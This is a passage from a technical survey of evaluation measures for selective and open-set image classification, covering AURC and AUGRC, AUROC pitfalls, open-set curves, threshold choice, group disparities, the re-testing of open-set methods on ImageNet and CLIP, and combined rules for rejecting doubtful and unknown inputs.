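Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalized risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of accepted inputs. Its average over coverage is the AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. A's generalized risk is 10% for the first three coverage levels and 20% for the other seven, which averages 0.17. B's is zero up to 70% coverage and then 10%, 20% and 30%, which averages 0.06. An error at rank 1 now counts only twice as much as one halfway down the list. Chow's expected cost is generalized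 risk plus the cost of a rejection multiplied by the share of inputs rejected.

For a large test set, the new measure has a simple formula in terms of accuracy a and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC)·a·(1 − a) + ½·(1 − a)².

The AUGRC is the probability that a randomly chosen input is misclassified but accepted when the confidence of another randomly chosen input is the threshold. (With only ten images, the formula is slightly off and gives 0.16 for A and 0.045 for B.) Raising either accuracy or AUROC while the other stays fixed always improves the AUGRC.

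A classifier can have a better AURC than another despite having both lower accuracy and lower AUROC. Suppose classifiers C and D each rank the same ten images from most to least confident. C mislabels the images it ranks first and tenth, while D mislabels those it ranks fourth, fifth and sixth. C has the higher accuracy, 80% against 70%, and the higher AUROC, 50% against 43%, but D has the better AURC, 0.26 against 0.30 (lower is better). C has the better AUGRC, 0.11 against 0.18, where lower is also better.

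AURC isn't obviously wrong here. Someone who needs answers for only 30% of the images should choose D, which gets all three right while C gets one wrong. Someone who needs answers for 90% should choose C, which makes one error while D makes three. Traub and colleagues accept selective risk for a system with a fixed threshold, where a patient can use it to see how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong. They object to averaging it over thresholds to compare methods.

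"Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems" (2024) compares 13 confidence scores on six real datasets. Switching from the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) to the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) changed the top three scores on five of the datasets. These changes are unlikely to be due to chance, because the rankings under each measure were stable across 500 resamplings of the test data.

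In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a score from Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a better ranking than one from Monte Carlo dropout, but dropout had the better AURC. Four of the Deep Gamblers network's 446 errors were among the most confident 27% of images. On a test set of 10,000 images, a single error at rank 1, the most confident prediction, adds 0.00098 to AURC, almost as much as all 446 errors would add together if they came last (about 0.0010). The four images were ambiguous or mislabeled in the dataset, so a few annotation mistakes can decide which method gets the better AURC.

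The objection partly corrects earlier advice from Jaeger, Lüth and Bungert, who worked on both papers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) had recommended AURC as the main measure for every method that tries to detect a classifier's errors. Measured by AURC, the maximum softmax probability was the best score overall in that study.

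The new measure hasn't displaced AURC, which *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) still describes as a popular summary. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both measures, which seems safest while readers may want either.

### When the requirement is known

Someone who knows how much risk an application can bear doesn't need an average over all thresholds. Coverage at a fixed risk is the largest share of inputs that a system can answer while its selective risk stays at or below a target. At a target of 1%, B can answer 70% of the images and A can't answer any. At a target of 20%, A can answer all ten images and B only eight. (A designer who knows the penalty for an error can instead compute an average score with that penalty, as Effective Reliability does for visual question answering.)

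Comparing real systems by area can also favor a different system than comparing them at a fixed requirement. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports an experiment in which one policy had the better area because it was ahead at coverages of 50% to 70%, but was the worse choice at 80%.

Reading the coverage off the test curve is slightly optimistic, because it uses the test labels to pick the threshold. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from their mass spectra, avoids this by choosing each threshold with the method that certifies a target risk, then reporting the coverage on separate data. It also checks that the risk on those data stays below the target.

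### Why AUROC can't compare classifiers

AUROC measures how well a confidence score separates a classifier's correct predictions from its errors. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue that it can assess one classifier but can't compare two. Each classifier makes different errors, so each AUROC is computed on a different split of correct and incorrect predictions.

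The digit classifier in the first table of this kind mislabelled the images it ranked fourth, eighth and tenth, and its AUROC was 76%. Suppose it also mislabelled the image it ranked ninth, with unchanged confidence. Its accuracy would fall from 70% to 60%, but its AUROC would rise to 88%, because a right answer with low confidence would have become an error with low confidence, which is easy to detect. AURC would correctly get worse, from 0.15 to 0.17. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) warns that comparisons by AUROC therefore encourage researchers to design methods that lower accuracy.

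*Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) defends comparing classifiers by AUROC. It argues that if a classifier were altered until it got every doubtful input wrong, a confidence threshold could separate all its errors from its right answers, and users could avoid every error. Among 484 real models, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy.

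The correlation is good evidence that real models don't usually gain AUROC by being less accurate. The argument about the altered classifier is weaker. At every threshold, the altered classifier answers the same inputs as the original and makes at least as many errors, so no user gains from the alteration. AUROC is still useful for comparing different scores on one fixed classifier, because the errors stay the same.

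Ashukha and colleagues consider AUROC valid for comparing how well classifiers detect unknown inputs. A letter is unknown to every digit classifier, so all of them have the same two groups to separate. But this use of AUROC ignores whether the known inputs get the right labels, as *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) points out. A classifier could label every 7 as a 1 and still have an AUROC of 100% if it gave every digit higher confidence than every letter.

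### A curve for known and unknown inputs

The open-set classification rate curve combines both tasks. Dhamija and colleagues adapted it from a curve used in face recognition. For each threshold, it plots two rates:

correct classification rate = known inputs accepted with the right label / all known inputs

false positive rate = unknown inputs accepted / all unknown inputs

Suppose the same digit classifier also receives five letters, to which it gives confidences of 0.96, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30.

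| Threshold | Correct classification rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.84 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.77 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.55 | 70% | 60% |
| 0 | 70% | 100% |

The last row shows the system without rejection, so its correct classification rate is the closed-set accuracy. To reject every letter, the classifier must also reject four of the seven inputs it would otherwise classify correctly.

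The curve depends only on the order of the scores. Dhamija and colleagues contrast it with a plot of accuracy against the confidence threshold. When they squared all the scores of one system, the new curve stayed the same, but the system looked better on the accuracy plot, even though a suitable threshold on the original scores would give the same decisions.

The correct classification rate is the same whether a classifier mislabels a known input, such as calling a 4 a 9, or declines to label it. A system therefore gets no credit for rejecting a known input that it would have mislabelled, although ambiguity rejection exists for that purpose. Jaeger and colleagues make a related complaint about tests that only measure how well a system detects outliers. In these tests, a confidence score does better by accepting known inputs, even when the classifier mislabels them.

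For tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues propose removing the known-class inputs that the classifier mislabels and computing AURC on the rest. The score then measures how well the classifier rejects unknown classes, but not how well it catches errors on known ones.

### Which unknowns, and how many

The two rates have separate denominators, so adding more letters of the same kind doesn't change them, though it can change plain accuracy with "unknown" counted as one more class. Results reported as the two rates are therefore easier to compare between tests.

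The share of unknown inputs still affects how often the system's answers are wrong. At a threshold of 0.84, the digit classifier answers for six digits in ten, gets one of those six wrong, and accepts one letter in five. As a result, 17% of its answers are wrong if one letter arrives for every 100 digits, and 81% are wrong if ten letters arrive for every digit. Both cases fall at the same point on the curve, so an engineer also needs an estimate of how often unknown inputs will arrive, which can't be obtained from the test.

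A small set of unknowns limits how low a false positive rate the test can measure. Dhamija and colleagues give no result for a rate of 0.01% on the unseen half of CIFAR-100, because with 4,500 images a single false positive is 0.02%. They had 10,032 Devanagari characters, so a rate of 0.01% means one accepted character. The result at that rate then depends on the one or two characters that the network most confidently classifies as digits.

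Ties in the scores can cause a similar problem. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) found that some methods give so many inputs a probability of 1, to any reasonable precision, that no threshold reaches a low false positive rate. The curve then stops short of the left edge, and the area under it can't be computed. The missing part matters most, because most applications need few false positives. The paper plots the false positive rate on a logarithmic axis to make low rates easier to see.

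The choice of unknowns can matter more than the choice of method. In Dhamija and colleagues' digit tests, the plain softmax network did far worse against Devanagari characters than against photographs. Raising the permitted false positive rate from 1% to 10% increased the network's correct classification rate on the Devanagari test from 7.8% to 90.1% and reduced Objectosphere's lead over it from 89 percentage points to 8.

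The order of methods can change along the curve as well. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and house numbers as the unknowns, the correct classification rates were:

| False positive rate | Background class | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 0.1% | 30.2% | 33.9% |
| 1% | 48.0% | 50.7% |
| 10% | 69.8% | 68.9% |

A claim that one method is better than another should state the false positive rate at which it holds. *GHOST* (2025) notes that the area under a curve can't show whether two curves cross, and asks researchers to publish the curves along with the area. It also reports the lowest false positive rate at which a system keeps 95% of its closed-set accuracy. For the digit classifier with five letters, that rate is 60%.

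### Choosing a threshold without seeing the unknowns

A curve shows how a classifier performs at every threshold, but a working system needs a single threshold, chosen before the unknown inputs arrive. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) tested how having to choose a threshold affects the ranking of models that judge whether one text is faithful to another. The model with the best area under the ROC curve was not the most accurate once the researchers had to set a threshold.

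Small changes in the threshold can greatly affect accuracy. In *ProtoConNet* (2025), a method for learning new image classes from a few examples, raising the threshold from 0.0021 to 0.0024 lowered accuracy on unknown classes from 86% to 75%. Accuracy on known classes hardly changed, so someone testing only on known inputs would have had little warning of the drop.

Many tests hide this difficulty. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* criticises researchers who tune the threshold on the test set and report only the best F-measure. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) puts a fifth of the examples from the unknown classes into the validation set, the data used to adjust a system before the final test. A threshold tuned on that set is therefore fitted to the classes that the test treats as unknown.

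One alternative is to set the threshold using only known inputs, for example so that the classifier accepts 90% of them. For the digit classifier, this gives a threshold of 0.55. However, this method doesn't control how many unknown inputs the classifier accepts. Here, it accepts three of the five letters.

Another option is to choose the threshold using stand-ins for unknown inputs. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) judged methods mainly by Operational Open-Set Accuracy, a measure that Cruz had introduced with other researchers. It is designed for an engineer who has to predict a system's accuracy before using it, so the threshold is chosen on validation data and kept fixed for the test.

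*SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on classes that differ only in fine details, rejects this measure because it needs a surrogate set of unknowns, often from another dataset. It instead reports the correct classification rate at a false positive rate of 5%. Both measures have drawbacks. If the surrogates are photographs that never score above 0.5, a threshold of 0.55 looks perfect but still lets in three letters. But to find the threshold for exactly 5% false positives, a researcher has to use the unknown test images, which an engineer won't have.

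No collection of stand-ins can establish how well a system will reject unknowns in use, because those unknowns are missing from its training data. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) calls data on unknowns difficult to assemble "representatively by construction". *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (2026) concludes that a hand-set threshold doesn't suit an arbitrary new setting, and adds the open-set curve to its measures. The curve allows methods to be compared more fairly, but an engineer must still choose a threshold.

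*Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2026) reports the curves as well as the final threshold, the accuracy on known people and the share of unknown people rejected. It averages results over three random divisions of the people into known and unknown, which is few but gives some protection against a lucky split.

### Groups behind the average

All these measures average over inputs, so they can improve while some people get worse results. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones and colleagues tested this on five datasets where a model can learn a misleading shortcut. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, including those who still need treatment.

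Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. For the group with the lowest accuracy at full coverage, the results were much poorer:

- **Photographs of celebrities:** accuracy on the worst group fell as coverage fell.
- **X-rays, birds and online comments:** it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
- **Sentence pairs:** it rose from 65% to 75% at half coverage, while accuracy on the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

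Jones and colleagues explain this with a margin, which is a prediction's confidence if the prediction is right and minus that confidence if it is wrong. A threshold τ removes every prediction with a margin between −τ and τ. If most of a group's margins are above zero, this removes a larger share of its errors than of its right answers, and if most are below zero, a smaller share. For a common class of symmetric margin distributions that includes the normal distribution, they prove that accuracy starting at 50% or more rises steadily as the threshold increases, while accuracy starting lower falls steadily.

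Suppose 90% of inputs come from a group whose margins are normally distributed with mean 1.5 and variance 1, and 10% come from a group with mean −0.5 and the same variance. Without rejection, accuracy is 93% in the large group and 31% in the small one. Rejecting inputs with absolute margins below 1 raises accuracy to 99% in the large group but lowers it to 18% in the small one. Overall accuracy still rises from 87% to 95%, so the risk-coverage curve doesn't show the small group's decline.

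A group can also fall behind others even as its accuracy rises. Jones and colleagues compared each system with an imaginary one that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them without regard to group. The real systems did substantially worse on the worst group, so their confidence scores added to the disparity. Dropout scores gave similar results, which suggests that softmax scores aren't the only cause.

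Reducing the disparity before adding a reject option worked best. Jones and colleagues trained networks to minimise the loss on whichever group had the highest loss, instead of the average loss. The groups then had similar accuracies at full coverage, and the worst group's accuracy rose consistently as coverage fell. Small gaps remained on the bird and X-ray datasets. This training requires group labels for all training examples, which many datasets lack.

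## Stronger classifiers and the re-testing of open-set methods, 2021 to 2026

By 2021, researchers had published many specialised methods for rejecting unknown classes. They reported that most of these methods greatly outperformed a plain classifier with a threshold on its maximum softmax probability. Vaze, Han, Vedaldi and Zisserman, in *Open-Set Recognition*, suspected that much of this gain came from comparing the new methods with badly trained classifiers.

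### Accuracy and the rejection of unknown classes

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers that were more accurate on known classes were also better at detecting unknown ones, although fitting the known classes very closely might be expected to hurt detection. They began with a small network and the standard tests, which split a dataset's classes into known and unknown. CIFAR-10 is split into six known classes and four unknown, and TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, into 20 known and 180 unknown. They trained the network with the ordinary loss and with two versions of ARPL, then one of the best specialised methods. For each class, ARPL learns a point in feature space that represents everything outside the class, and it treats an image as known if it lies far from any of these points. Across methods and datasets, the correlation between closed-set accuracy and AUROC was 0.95.

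Part of that correlation comes from differences in difficulty between the datasets. Digits are easy to label and unknown digits are easy to reject, while both tasks are hard on TinyImageNet. Pooling the two datasets would produce a correlation even if accuracy had no effect on rejection within either one.

A larger experiment avoids this problem by keeping the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known ones and varying the architecture. The correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes were close in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 when they were distant. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 in both cases. A vision transformer departed from the trend, but it had an unfair advantage because its earlier training included some of the "unknown" classes.

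### A better-trained baseline

If accuracy and AUROC rise together, ordinary advances in image classification should also help classifiers detect unknown classes. Vaze and colleagues tested this on TinyImageNet by improving the training in steps. They used the largest logit as the confidence score.

| Training | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the data | 64.3% | 69.6% |
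| 200 passes, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Stronger random changes to the images | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 passes | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Learning-rate warm-up and label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Five networks combined | 85.3% | 84.0% |

Most earlier papers had reported an AUROC of 57.7% for the plain classifier on this test. That figure came from a study whose published code trained for only 30 passes over the data. Training for another 70 passes, with no change to the method, raised the AUROC by more than ten points.

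Some training changes help with unknown classes more than their effect on accuracy would suggest. In the second row, accuracy rises by 13 points and AUROC by 5. Warm-up and label smoothing, which softens the training targets so that the right class no longer counts as 100% certain, add 2 points of accuracy and 5 of AUROC.

The next table compares AUROC on two of the six standard tests and on average over all six. ARPL + CS is the version of ARPL that also trains on generated confusing examples.

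| Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, as earlier papers reported it | 67.7% | 57.7% | 79.0% |
| Softmax, better training | 90.1% | 82.7% | 92.8% |
| Largest logit, better training | 93.6% | 83.0% | 94.6% |
| ARPL + CS, as published | 91.0% | 78.2% | 93.0% |
| ARPL + CS, better training | 93.9% | 82.5% | 94.5% |

The plain classifier gained 15.6 points on average, about 13.9 from better training and about 1.7 from switching to the largest logit. It beat the best earlier results on four of the six tests. ARPL + CS also improved with better training, but it no longer outperformed the plain classifier.

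### What the largest logit keeps

If the last layer has no bias terms, each logit is the product of the feature vector's length, the class weight vector's length, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Longer feature vectors therefore give logits of larger magnitude.

Training with the ordinary loss makes this length informative. Suppose a two-class network gives logits of 2 and 0. Doubling the feature vector's length lowers the loss from 0.13 to 0.02 if the first class is right, but raises it from 2.13 to 4.02 if the second is right. The network can therefore reduce its loss by lengthening the vectors of images it gets right and shortening those of images it gets wrong. Vaze and colleagues observed that the vectors of known images grew much more during training than those of unknown images, which fits Dhamija and colleagues' earlier finding. Vaze and colleagues argue that a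 network treats unknown images much like difficult known ones.

They also say that the softmax cancels this information about length, which is only partly true. The softmax removes the overall level of the logits but still responds to length. For example, doubling logits of 2, 1 and 0 raises the largest probability from 67% to 87%.

A photograph of a cat that looks somewhat like a dog might get logits of 10 for "cat", 8 for "dog" and 0 for "horse", while an unknown animal that faintly resembles a cat gets 4, 0 and 0. The softmax probability of "cat" is 88% for the real cat and 96% for the unknown animal, which ranks them in the wrong order. The largest logit ranks them correctly. However, the first image is more likely than most to be mislabelled because its top two logits are close, and the largest logit does not reflect this, so it suits novelty rejection better than ambiguity rejection.

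The first TinyImageNet network had the same trade-off. Switching from softmax to the largest logit raised its AUROC from 68.9% to 69.6%. But the switch lowered the area under the open-set classification rate curve, which also counts wrong labels on known images, from 51.4% to 50.7%.

### Unknown classes that differ in meaning

In one standard test, the known classes are aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks from CIFAR-10, and the unknown classes, such as bees and porcupines, come from CIFAR-100. The test can't show whether a network rejects a bee because it recognises no vehicle or because the two datasets differ in colour or texture.

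It is also unclear what counts as a new class when so few are known. Vaze and colleagues imagine a classifier that has seen only Labradors and British Shorthair cats. A poodle belongs to a new class if the classes are breeds, but not if they are species.

Their Semantic Shift Benchmark therefore uses datasets whose classes differ in one clear respect, such as species of bird, model of car or variant of aircraft. For birds, annotators had marked 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, and an unknown species counts as hard if its attributes closely match those of a known one. For cars, the hardest unknowns share their make, model and body type with a known class and differ only in the year. The benchmark also includes an ImageNet part, where closeness is the number of steps between two classes in a tree that arranges them by meaning.

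On ImageNet, the plain classifier's AUROC was 78.7% for the distant classes and 72.8% for the close ones. Raising the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the AUROC by only about 0.6 points, which is evidence against openness as a measure of difficulty. Differences in style can even have the opposite effect from differences in meaning, making unknown images harder to detect. A network trained on CIFAR-100 separated known images from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 77.7%, but from random noise with an AUROC of only 73.5%.

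The ImageNet part has a serious flaw, however. Rabinowitz and colleagues, citing Bitterwolf and others, warn that its unknown images overlap with the known classes by more than 40%. A classifier that correctly recognises a known object in such an image is counted as wrong.

### Fifteen combinations on ImageNet

In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor, Suter and Günther tested whether specialised methods still help on larger images. They trained ResNet-50 networks with the ordinary softmax loss, with a background class, and with the Entropic Open-Set loss, which trains a network to assign equal probability to every known class on background examples. They applied five scoring methods to each network: the maximum softmax probability, the largest logit, OpenMax, the Extreme Value Machine and PROSER. PROSER adds outputs for unknown inputs and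 trains them on blends of features from two known classes.

They ran all 15 combinations on three protocols:

- **Protocol 1:** the known classes are dogs, the background classes are other four-legged animals, and the unknown classes are distant things such as vehicles and food.
- **Protocol 2:** the known and background classes are both dogs, and the unknown classes are other four-legged animals.
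- **Protocol 3:** known, background and unknown classes come from the same broad categories, so all three are similar.

The largest logit had the best AUROC on every protocol, as expected from Vaze and colleagues' results. The table instead shows the share of known images that the system accepts and labels correctly when it accepts 1% or 10% of the unknown images. The softmax and largest-logit columns are for the network trained with the ordinary loss.

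| Protocol | Unknowns accepted | Softmax | Largest logit | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 31.9% | 50.3% | 58.6% (OpenMax, Entropic Open-Set) |
| 1 | 10% | 55.0% | 65.6% | 68.7% (PROSER, Entropic Open-Set) |
| 2 | 1% | 18.9% | 28.0% | 28.7% (PROSER, Entropic Open-Set) |
| 2 | 10% | 44.0% | 50.1% | 50.2% (PROSER, Entropic Open-Set) |
| 3 | 1% | – | 21.1% | 29.4% (softmax, Entropic Open-Set) |
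| 3 | 10% | 54.0% | 51.9% | 57.4% (OpenMax, Entropic Open-Set) |

The missing entry is a rate that no threshold could reach. The largest logit clearly improves on softmax on the first protocol and nearly ties with the best combination on the second. On the third, where unknown classes resemble known ones, it does worse than softmax at 10%. Bisgin and colleagues conclude that no method improved reasonably on a plain softmax threshold on this protocol.

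The Entropic Open-Set loss appears in every row of the last column, but it helped most when the images to reject came from classes included in training. On the third protocol, at the 10% level and with the softmax score, it raised the rate from 43% to 66% when those images came from the background classes, but only from 54% to 57% when they came from classes absent from training.

This comparison tests only half of the simple recipe, the use of the largest logit as the score. The largest logit was not the best score for every purpose. All the networks had the same architecture and similar accuracy, so the results provide little evidence about whether a more accurate classifier would have rejected more unknown images.

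### A list of labels instead of a training set

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from huge collections of captioned images. They turn an image and a piece of text into vectors that lie close together when the two match. To classify an image, a user supplies a list of label texts, and the model picks the one whose vector is most similar to the image's. The user can change the list without retraining the model.

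Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, point out that the list of class names given to a vision-language model imposes a closed-set assumption, even though the model has been trained on almost every kind of object. If the list contains "cat" and "dog" and the photograph shows a horse, the model still picks one of the two, even if it would have recognised the horse with "horse" on the list.

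They tested six models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, showing each image twice. The first time, the models could choose from all 1,000 labels. The second time, the true label was missing, so any of the 999 remaining answers was an error. A good confidence score should rank the correct answers from the first round above the forced errors from the second.

LanguageBind, the most accurate of the six, labelled 78.5% of the images correctly in the first round, and CLIP labelled 62.1% correctly. With thresholds set to keep 95% of each model's correct answers, 58% of LanguageBind's accepted answers were right, and 46% of CLIP's. These percentages are low partly because more than half of the answers in the test were forced errors. The same thresholds accepted about 53% of LanguageBind's answers on images whose true label was missing, and about 69% of CLIP's. For 95% of LanguageBind's accepted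 answers to be right, the threshold had to reject about 89% of its correct answers.

The test is hard because ImageNet has many dog breeds, so removing one leaves similar breeds on the list. A user whose list covers only vehicles would probably have less trouble rejecting a dog.

In vision-language models such as CLIP, the similarities between the image and the texts serve as the logits. For all five models where Miller and colleagues report both scores, the largest similarity had a lower AUROC than the softmax. For CLIP, the AUROCs were 72.2% and 79.7%, respectively. A likely reason is that cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, so it discards the length of the image's vector, which makes the largest logit useful in an ordinary classifier.

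### Why more labels don't solve it

Miller and colleagues tried adding labels that mean "something else". They used random strings such as "braxl", or random vectors, and treated an image as unknown if one of these matched it best. With 2,500 random strings, the forced errors of the model ImageBind fell from 50,000 to 22,872, but its accuracy on known images also fell, from 76.8% to 68.4%. With 2,500 random vectors, the model SigLIP made only 2,258 forced errors, but its accuracy fell from 75.7% to 21.1%. For CLIP, the random strings mostly caught low-confidence errors that a threshold would have rejected anyway.

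Another remedy, putting every noun in the dictionary on the list of labels, has the drawback that each extra label is one more chance for a wrong text to match an image better than the right one. When Miller and colleagues added related classes to the list, both accuracy and the rejection of unknowns got worse.

### Newer networks and newer scores

Researchers have continued to develop better confidence scores for ordinary classifiers. Rabinowitz and colleagues compared six scores on five large ImageNet networks, each with four sets of unknown images. The largest logit did worse than softmax in all 20 comparisons, measured by the area under the open-set classification rate curve. PostMax, which divides the largest logit by the length of the feature vector, beat softmax in 19.

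PostMax relies on the observation that unknown images have longer feature vectors than known ones, the reverse of what Vaze and colleagues found. Rabinowitz and colleagues see no consistent pattern in either direction and offer another explanation. A logit is a sum of features multiplied by weights, and many of a class's weights are close to zero, so an unknown image can have very unusual values in those features with little effect on its logit. Their score, COSTARR, compares an image with the average of its predicted class, using the features both before and after this weighting, and multiplies the result by the rescaled logit. For one ImageNet class, the average logit was 9.0 for known images and 8.1 for the most confident unknown ones, while their average COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37.

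COSTARR had the largest area in all 20 comparisons. On NINCO, a set of unknown images checked for overlap with ImageNet, replacing ResNet-50 with the newer network Hiera-H raised the area for softmax from 0.664 to 0.760, and then replacing softmax with COSTARR raised it to 0.812. Changing the network made the larger difference, but part of that gain comes from labeling known images more accurately, which also increases the area.

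Large pretrained models have an advantage too. *Open Horizons* (2025) reports softmax AUROCs of 60% for a frozen ResNet-50 and 84% for a frozen CLIP model. Two scores based on distances between feature vectors were close to chance with ResNet-50 but slightly better than softmax with CLIP, so the best score depends on the network. CLIP's training data probably included many of the classes that the test treats as unknown, much like the vision transformer's in Vaze and colleagues' experiment. Even so, when required to reject 95% of the unknown images, CLIP had a false positive rate of about 38% at best.

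New training losses now often bring small gains. In *SmoothOperator*, a modified form of label smoothing improved fine-grained results with PostMax by less than 2% and sometimes made them slightly worse.

### What the correlation leaves open

Accuracy and rejection were also correlated among the six vision-language models. Miller and colleagues measured rejection with the area under a precision-recall curve, which tends to rise with accuracy because a more accurate model contributes more correct answers to the test. But AUROC, which does not depend on the sizes of the two groups, also correlates with accuracy across the six models, at about 0.87. Miller and colleagues found no clear relationship among seven object detectors, which also have to locate objects in the image. The detector with the best ordinary performance was the worst at separating its correct detections from errors on unlisted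 objects.

Closed-set accuracy also becomes less informative as it approaches 100%, because systems with nearly equal accuracy can differ more at a strict threshold. In *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026), two systems recognised known cows from muzzle photographs with accuracies of 99.5% and 99.9%. When unknown cows were included and the permitted false alarm rate was 0.1%, the systems identified 93.6% and 96.1% of the known cows, using thresholds chosen on the test data.

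Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. With unlimited data, minimising the ordinary loss gives perfectly calibrated probabilities, so a better classifier's confidence should indicate more reliably when it is likely to be wrong. However, calibration concerns only inputs drawn from the known classes. A digit classifier can be perfectly calibrated on digits and still label every letter as a digit with 99% confidence. The explanation therefore also assumes that the network's predictions are uncertain for unknown images, which is often true but not guaranteed by training.

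The correlation can help an engineer choose between two networks, but not predict how many unknown inputs the chosen one will accept, because the same network, with the same accuracy, can do well on one set of unknowns and badly on another. Vaze and colleagues' car classifier was 97.1% accurate on known car models. Its area under the open-set classification rate curve was 92.2% for the easier unknown cars and 81.1% for the harder ones.

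## Doubtful, unknown and hostile inputs under one rule, 2019 to 2026

A confidence threshold rejects inputs that leave the classifier uncertain. In *Learning and the Unknown* (2019), Boult and colleagues objected that "uncertain is not unknown". A smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9 is uncertain, but it belongs to a known class. A classifier can also be almost certain about an unknown input. In the earlier example of two overlapping classes, an input nine standard deviations from the nearer class got a probability above 99.9999%.

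Boult and colleagues argued that a background class isn't enough either. For example, Dhamija and colleagues trained a digit network with letters as the background, and it still misclassified some Devanagari characters as digits.

A designer can still handle both problems with one rule, by putting the two kinds of mistake on the same scale of costs.

### The combined rule

Let u be the probability that an input comes from an unknown class, and let m be the largest class probability if the input is known. An error on a known input costs 1, accepting an unknown input costs k, and a rejection costs d. If the system answers, its expected cost is

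(1 − u)(1 − m) + ku.

The first term covers known inputs with a wrong label, and the second covers unknown inputs. The system should reject when this sum exceeds d.

When u = 0, this is Chow's rule. Suppose a digit classifier gives "7" a probability of 0.99, but there is a 30% chance that the image shows a letter (u = 0.3). With k = 1 and d = 0.1, the expected loss from answering is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 = 0.307, which is more than d, so the system should reject the image. Chow's rule alone would accept it, because 0.01 is below 0.1.

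The table shows the highest u at which the system should still answer when a rejection costs 0.1.

| Largest class probability m | Highest u, k = 1 | Highest u, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 9.9% | 2.0% |
| 0.99 | 9.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.95 | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% |

Above 99%, extra confidence in the label hardly matters, and nearly everything depends on u.

The softmax output doesn't determine u. One image might be a 7 with probability 0.99 and a 1 with probability 0.01, and another might be a letter with probability 0.3, a 7 with probability 0.693 and a 1 with probability 0.007. A softmax over the digits divides the second image's digit probabilities by 0.7 to make them sum to 1, so it gives "7" 99% for both images. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, prove that in some problems no threshold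 on the maximum softmax probability gives the best decisions. A threshold on the largest logit can fail too, because the logit also carries no information about where unknown inputs fall.

### A sum or a product

Dividing both sides of the combined rule by 1 − u and rearranging gives another form of it:

reject when (1 − m) + (k − d)·u/(1 − u) > d.

The odds u/(1 − u) are proportional to the density ratio g(x), which is how common an input like x is among unknown inputs divided by how common it is among known ones. The best score is therefore a weighted sum of the chance of an ordinary error and the density ratio.

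Narasimhan and colleagues derive a rule of this form. Theirs charges nothing for rejecting an unknown input, which changes the weight from k − d to k. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, reach a weighted sum from a different starting point. Their user sets no cost for a rejection but fixes t, the smallest share of known inputs that the system must accept. Within that limit, the system minimises

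(1 − α) × (error rate among accepted known inputs) + α × (share of unknown inputs accepted),

where α says how much the second problem matters. The best score is (1 − m) + g(x)·αt/(1 − α), and the system rejects inputs whose score is above a threshold. With α = 0.5 and t = 0.9, an image with m = 0.99 and g = 0.5 scores 0.46. A clearly familiar image with m = 0.6 scores 0.40, so the system would reject the confident but unfamiliar image first.

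Xia and Bouganis had already combined two scores in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022). Their method, SIRC, multiplies them. With the softmax as the first score, an input's doubt is

(1 − m)·(1 + exp(−b(s − a))),

where s is a score that tends to be low for unknown inputs, such as the size of the feature vector, and a and b are constants set on known data. For a familiar input the second factor is close to 1, which leaves the softmax ranking almost unchanged. For an unfamiliar one it might be 21, and the doubt of an image with m = 0.95 then rises from 0.05 to 1.05.

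But if the unfamiliar image has m = 0.9999, its doubt rises only to 0.0021, still less than the doubt for a familiar image with m = 0.99. In a product, near-certainty about the label can cancel the evidence of novelty. Boult and colleagues warned about such inputs, which are unknown but look certain. In a sum, a high density ratio counts in full however certain the label is.

### Why the usual scores don't cover both

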